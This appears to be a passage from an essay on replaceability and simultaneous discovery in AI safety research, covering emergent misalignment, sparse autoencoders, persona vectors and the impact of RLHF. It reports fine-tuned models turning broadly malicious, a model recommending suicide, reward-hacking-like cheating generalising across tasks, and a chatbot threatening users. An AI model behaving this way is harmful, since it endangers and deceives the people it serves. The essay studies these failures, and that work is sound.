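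One commenter's example from AI safety was logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and improves them over time. The probabilities work like market prices, and no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited amount. The commenter had expected a standard paradox of logic to make such a method impossible, and thought that nobody else had been close to discovering it.

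That may well be right, although the paper built on older work that connected probability with betting. But logical induction seems to have had little effect on how companies train or test their models. Rediscovery can be rare because few people recognized a problem's value or because the problem had little value.

A finding from February 2025 has had more practical influence. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

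Discovering emergent misalignment took few resources. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples adapted from a dataset that another group had published about a year earlier, and nobody else seems to have reported the effect in the meantime. But others were fairly close to finding it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mention work from 2024 in which models that learned one way of cheating on a task went on to cheat in others. They also describe an internal version of GPT-4o, without the usual safety training, that recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. They think this was probably another case of bad behavior spreading beyond what the training taught. OpenAI might therefore have soon discovered the effect on its own.

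### Three weeks apart in 2023

Safety researchers also make the same discoveries at the same time. In the fall of 2023, two groups showed that a *sparse autoencoder* can find understandable features inside a language model. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the units one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's internal activity x as a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list. Training minimizes

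‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes errors in it, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in mid-September 2023. They applied the method to small public language models and found that the features were easier to interpret than individual units. Anthropic published a paper about three weeks later that split 512 units of a tiny one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Anthropic's paper added a much more detailed study of individual features, with human ratings, and evidence that similar features appear in different models.

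The two groups had a common background. In 2022, Anthropic published a theory of how networks store more features than they have units. That December, Lee Sharkey, who later became one of Cunningham's co-authors, and two others posted early results with sparse autoencoders. By the fall of 2023, h was probably high, and either paper alone would have given other researchers the basic method. If we counted only priority, Anthropic's paper would have been worth almost nothing. But Anthropic also had its own large models, and in 2024 it applied the method to a commercial one.

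### Four groups and one kind of direction

Emergent misalignment led to an even closer cluster of discoveries. Several groups wanted to know what changes inside a model when narrow training makes it broadly malicious.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February | Betley and colleagues report emergent misalignment |
| May | Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program look for the cause in two public models |
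| Mid-June | Anna Soligo and colleagues report a single internal direction that controls it |
| June 18 | OpenAI announces that it has found "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o |
| June 24 | Wang and colleagues post OpenAI's full paper |
| August 1 | Anthropic announces its work on persona vectors |
| By September 12 | The Fellows release their partial results |

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space can correspond to a trait. Soligo and colleagues found theirs by averaging the activity during malicious answers and subtracting the average during normal ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does nearly the same with 50 pairs of answers to the same prompts:

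v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h̄ᵢ,malicious − h̄ᵢ,normal), with N = 50

Here h̄ is the average activity over one answer, not the rediscovery rate. Adding Soligo's direction to a normal model's activity made the model misaligned, and removing the direction from several misaligned models improved their behavior.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a different method. They searched the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder for those that became more active after bad training, then turned these up or down to test which could cause or suppress misalignment. Ten features stood out. The one with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm.

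OpenAI's paper also had results with more direct practical use. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while ordinary tests still found no misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) extended the approach to other traits, including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. It describes using the directions for these traits to predict and control changes in a model's character.

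The discovery of such a direction was therefore a multiple, with a gap of about a week. Simple averaging would have found a similar direction without sparse autoencoders. But averaging doesn't separate the different features, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that the result may partly reflect differences in style or content. Wang and colleagues also say they made progress faster with sparse autoencoders than with simpler methods. A fair estimate of what the autoencoders contributed here is what they added beyond averaging.

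The groups weren't isolated from one another. They had all read Betley's paper, and OpenAI's paper thanks several Anthropic researchers for feedback, including Jack Lindsey, who mentored the Fellows' project.

That project is a rare documented example of what Merton called a forestalled multiple. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) explains that the Fellows were excited about the idea but stopped after learning of OpenAI's similar work. If they hadn't later shared their unfinished results, the record would include one fewer group. Lindsey also worked on the persona vectors paper, so OpenAI's success may have freed some effort for a different project. *Superintelligence 29* describes replaceability as this kind of rearrangement of who works on what and when. A full account of one researcher's impact would have to include what everyone else did instead because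 of that researcher's work.

### What the second group contributes

The calculation gives the second discoverer no credit, which is plainly wrong in the Fellows' case. OpenAI's evidence came from GPT-4o, whose inner workings outsiders can't examine. The Fellows found similar features in two much smaller public models, with autoencoders about a sixteenth the size of OpenAI's. When they removed ten of the features from one layer of each model, misaligned answers became much less common, though they didn't disappear. However, in one model the features became surprisingly active even after training on good data.

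A second group's independent test can lead a company to adopt a safety method that another group thought of first. Suppose a new method has a 60% chance of working as its discoverers think, and an independent test would succeed 90% of the time if they are right and 20% of the time if they are wrong. A successful test then raises the probability that they are right to 87%. A company that requires at least 80% would adopt the method only after the second group's test.

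Adoption can also depend on who makes the discovery. Suppose a company would take a year to start using a method that an outside group published today, but only a month to start using one its own staff had developed. If an employee finds the same method two months from now, the company starts using it nine months earlier than it otherwise would have, even though the employee discovered nothing new.

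The largest effect that the calculation leaves out may be opening a line of work. In July 2026, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, were still testing a direction of this kind in a family of public models. Another follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found features that seem to protect a model from misalignment but have little power to cause it. If each step depends on the one before, finding the first step six months early can bring all the later ones forward. A commenter on Wentworth's post made this argument for small gains in general. It holds only if later researchers would have been waiting for that step. If they have to wait for better models anyway, the early start may gain nothing.

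Projects also train people. In his chapter, Bostrom recommends building a group of capable people who can respond as new information arrives, and a fellowship can do this even if another laboratory publishes first. A supervisor might reasonably train a new researcher on a popular problem, because mistakes are easier to spot when the answer is known.

### When the same argument excuses harm

The argument that someone else would have done the work makes safety research seem less valuable, but people also use it to argue that safety research did little harm. A well-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step toward harder alignment problems. RLHF later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which raised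 the question of whether the work had mainly sped up AI development.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, argued that RLHF research had done little to speed up AI development. As models became more useful, somebody was nearly certain to train them with RLHF, and Christiano thought that other methods worked almost as well. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

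If the argument is right, it reduces the benefits too. Suppose a method does b units of good and c units of harm each year until the deadline. The first discoverer's net effect is

(b − c) × (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

The second factor is always positive, so a high h makes the effect smaller but can't change its sign. A replaceable researcher on a harmful project therefore does less harm, but still does some. If b is 3 and c is 5, then with five years left the net effect is −0.5 when h is 4 and −7.9 when h is 0.1.

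The net impact can switch between positive and negative if the benefits and harms have different rediscovery rates. The most defensible version of Christiano's case relies on this difference. Companies had strong commercial reasons to develop RLHF, so they would have developed it anyway. They had less reason to study where it fails, so the early start could have helped that research more than it helped the products. Christiano also thought that companies might otherwise have used a cruder method that was harder to adjust.

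A commenter on the post noticed that people had sometimes argued both ways, since defenders of RLHF had earlier said that it would probably not happen without them, which made their work valuable. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it eventually, and that doing it early was valuable because people could start sooner on the next problem. This is consistent, but it means the benefit depends on what people did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working later. He had expected some of it to succeed with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. Compute therefore probably limited part of that research, and having RLHF early saved little time there.

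The two also disagreed about how much harm there was to discount. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The commenter thought ChatGPT had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks, mostly by attracting investment. Both estimates cover the whole release, of which RLHF was only one part. Christiano thought training on well-written example conversations would have had a similar effect. As a counterexample, the commenter cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently launched without RLHF and had threatened some users. Christiano suspected that Microsoft had just trained it badly.

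### Taking the job

People reason the same way about jobs at AI companies. If the company would otherwise hire somebody almost as good, taking the job seems to change very little.

This leaves out what the other candidate does instead. Suppose the next-best applicant is 90% as productive as the person hired. The hire then adds only a tenth of a worker's output to that company, but the other applicant is free to work elsewhere. If they join a rival AI company without displacing anyone, they add nine-tenths there, and the industry gains a full worker's output in total. If they leave the field, the industry gains only the tenth. The effect therefore depends on whether companies are short of positions or of people, which nobody seems to have measured for safety staff or for the people who build the models.

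Replaceability also affects how people assign blame. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg model judgments of responsibility by simulating what would probably have happened if someone else had taken a person's place. This may explain why "someone else would have done it" sounds like a reasonable excuse. But how people judge responsibility can't show that the excuse is a good one, particularly when many people use it at once.

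The forty groups in the earlier example would each need ten years alone, but together they need three months. If one group leaves, the expected wait grows by a little over two days, so each group can truthfully say that leaving would make almost no difference. If 39 of them leave for that reason, the expected wait grows to ten years. The 39 separate estimates add up to a delay of about three months, but the real delay is nine years and nine months.

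Each estimate is correct only while the others stay. This matters for harmful work, because each of forty companies can excuse itself with an argument that is true for that company but doesn't hold for all forty together. It matters just as much for useful work, because if every safety researcher left the popular problems for obscure ones, h would fall on the popular problems and somebody would have to go back. Wentworth's advice is good for a few more people at a time, as long as they check how many others are following it.

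One person leaving still can't produce the effect of the whole group leaving. Refusing a job because of what would happen if everyone refused makes more sense when the refusal influences other people, or when they have agreed to act together. In a philosophy paper on AI policy, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that movements of the workers who build advanced AI may be the most effective way to survive it.
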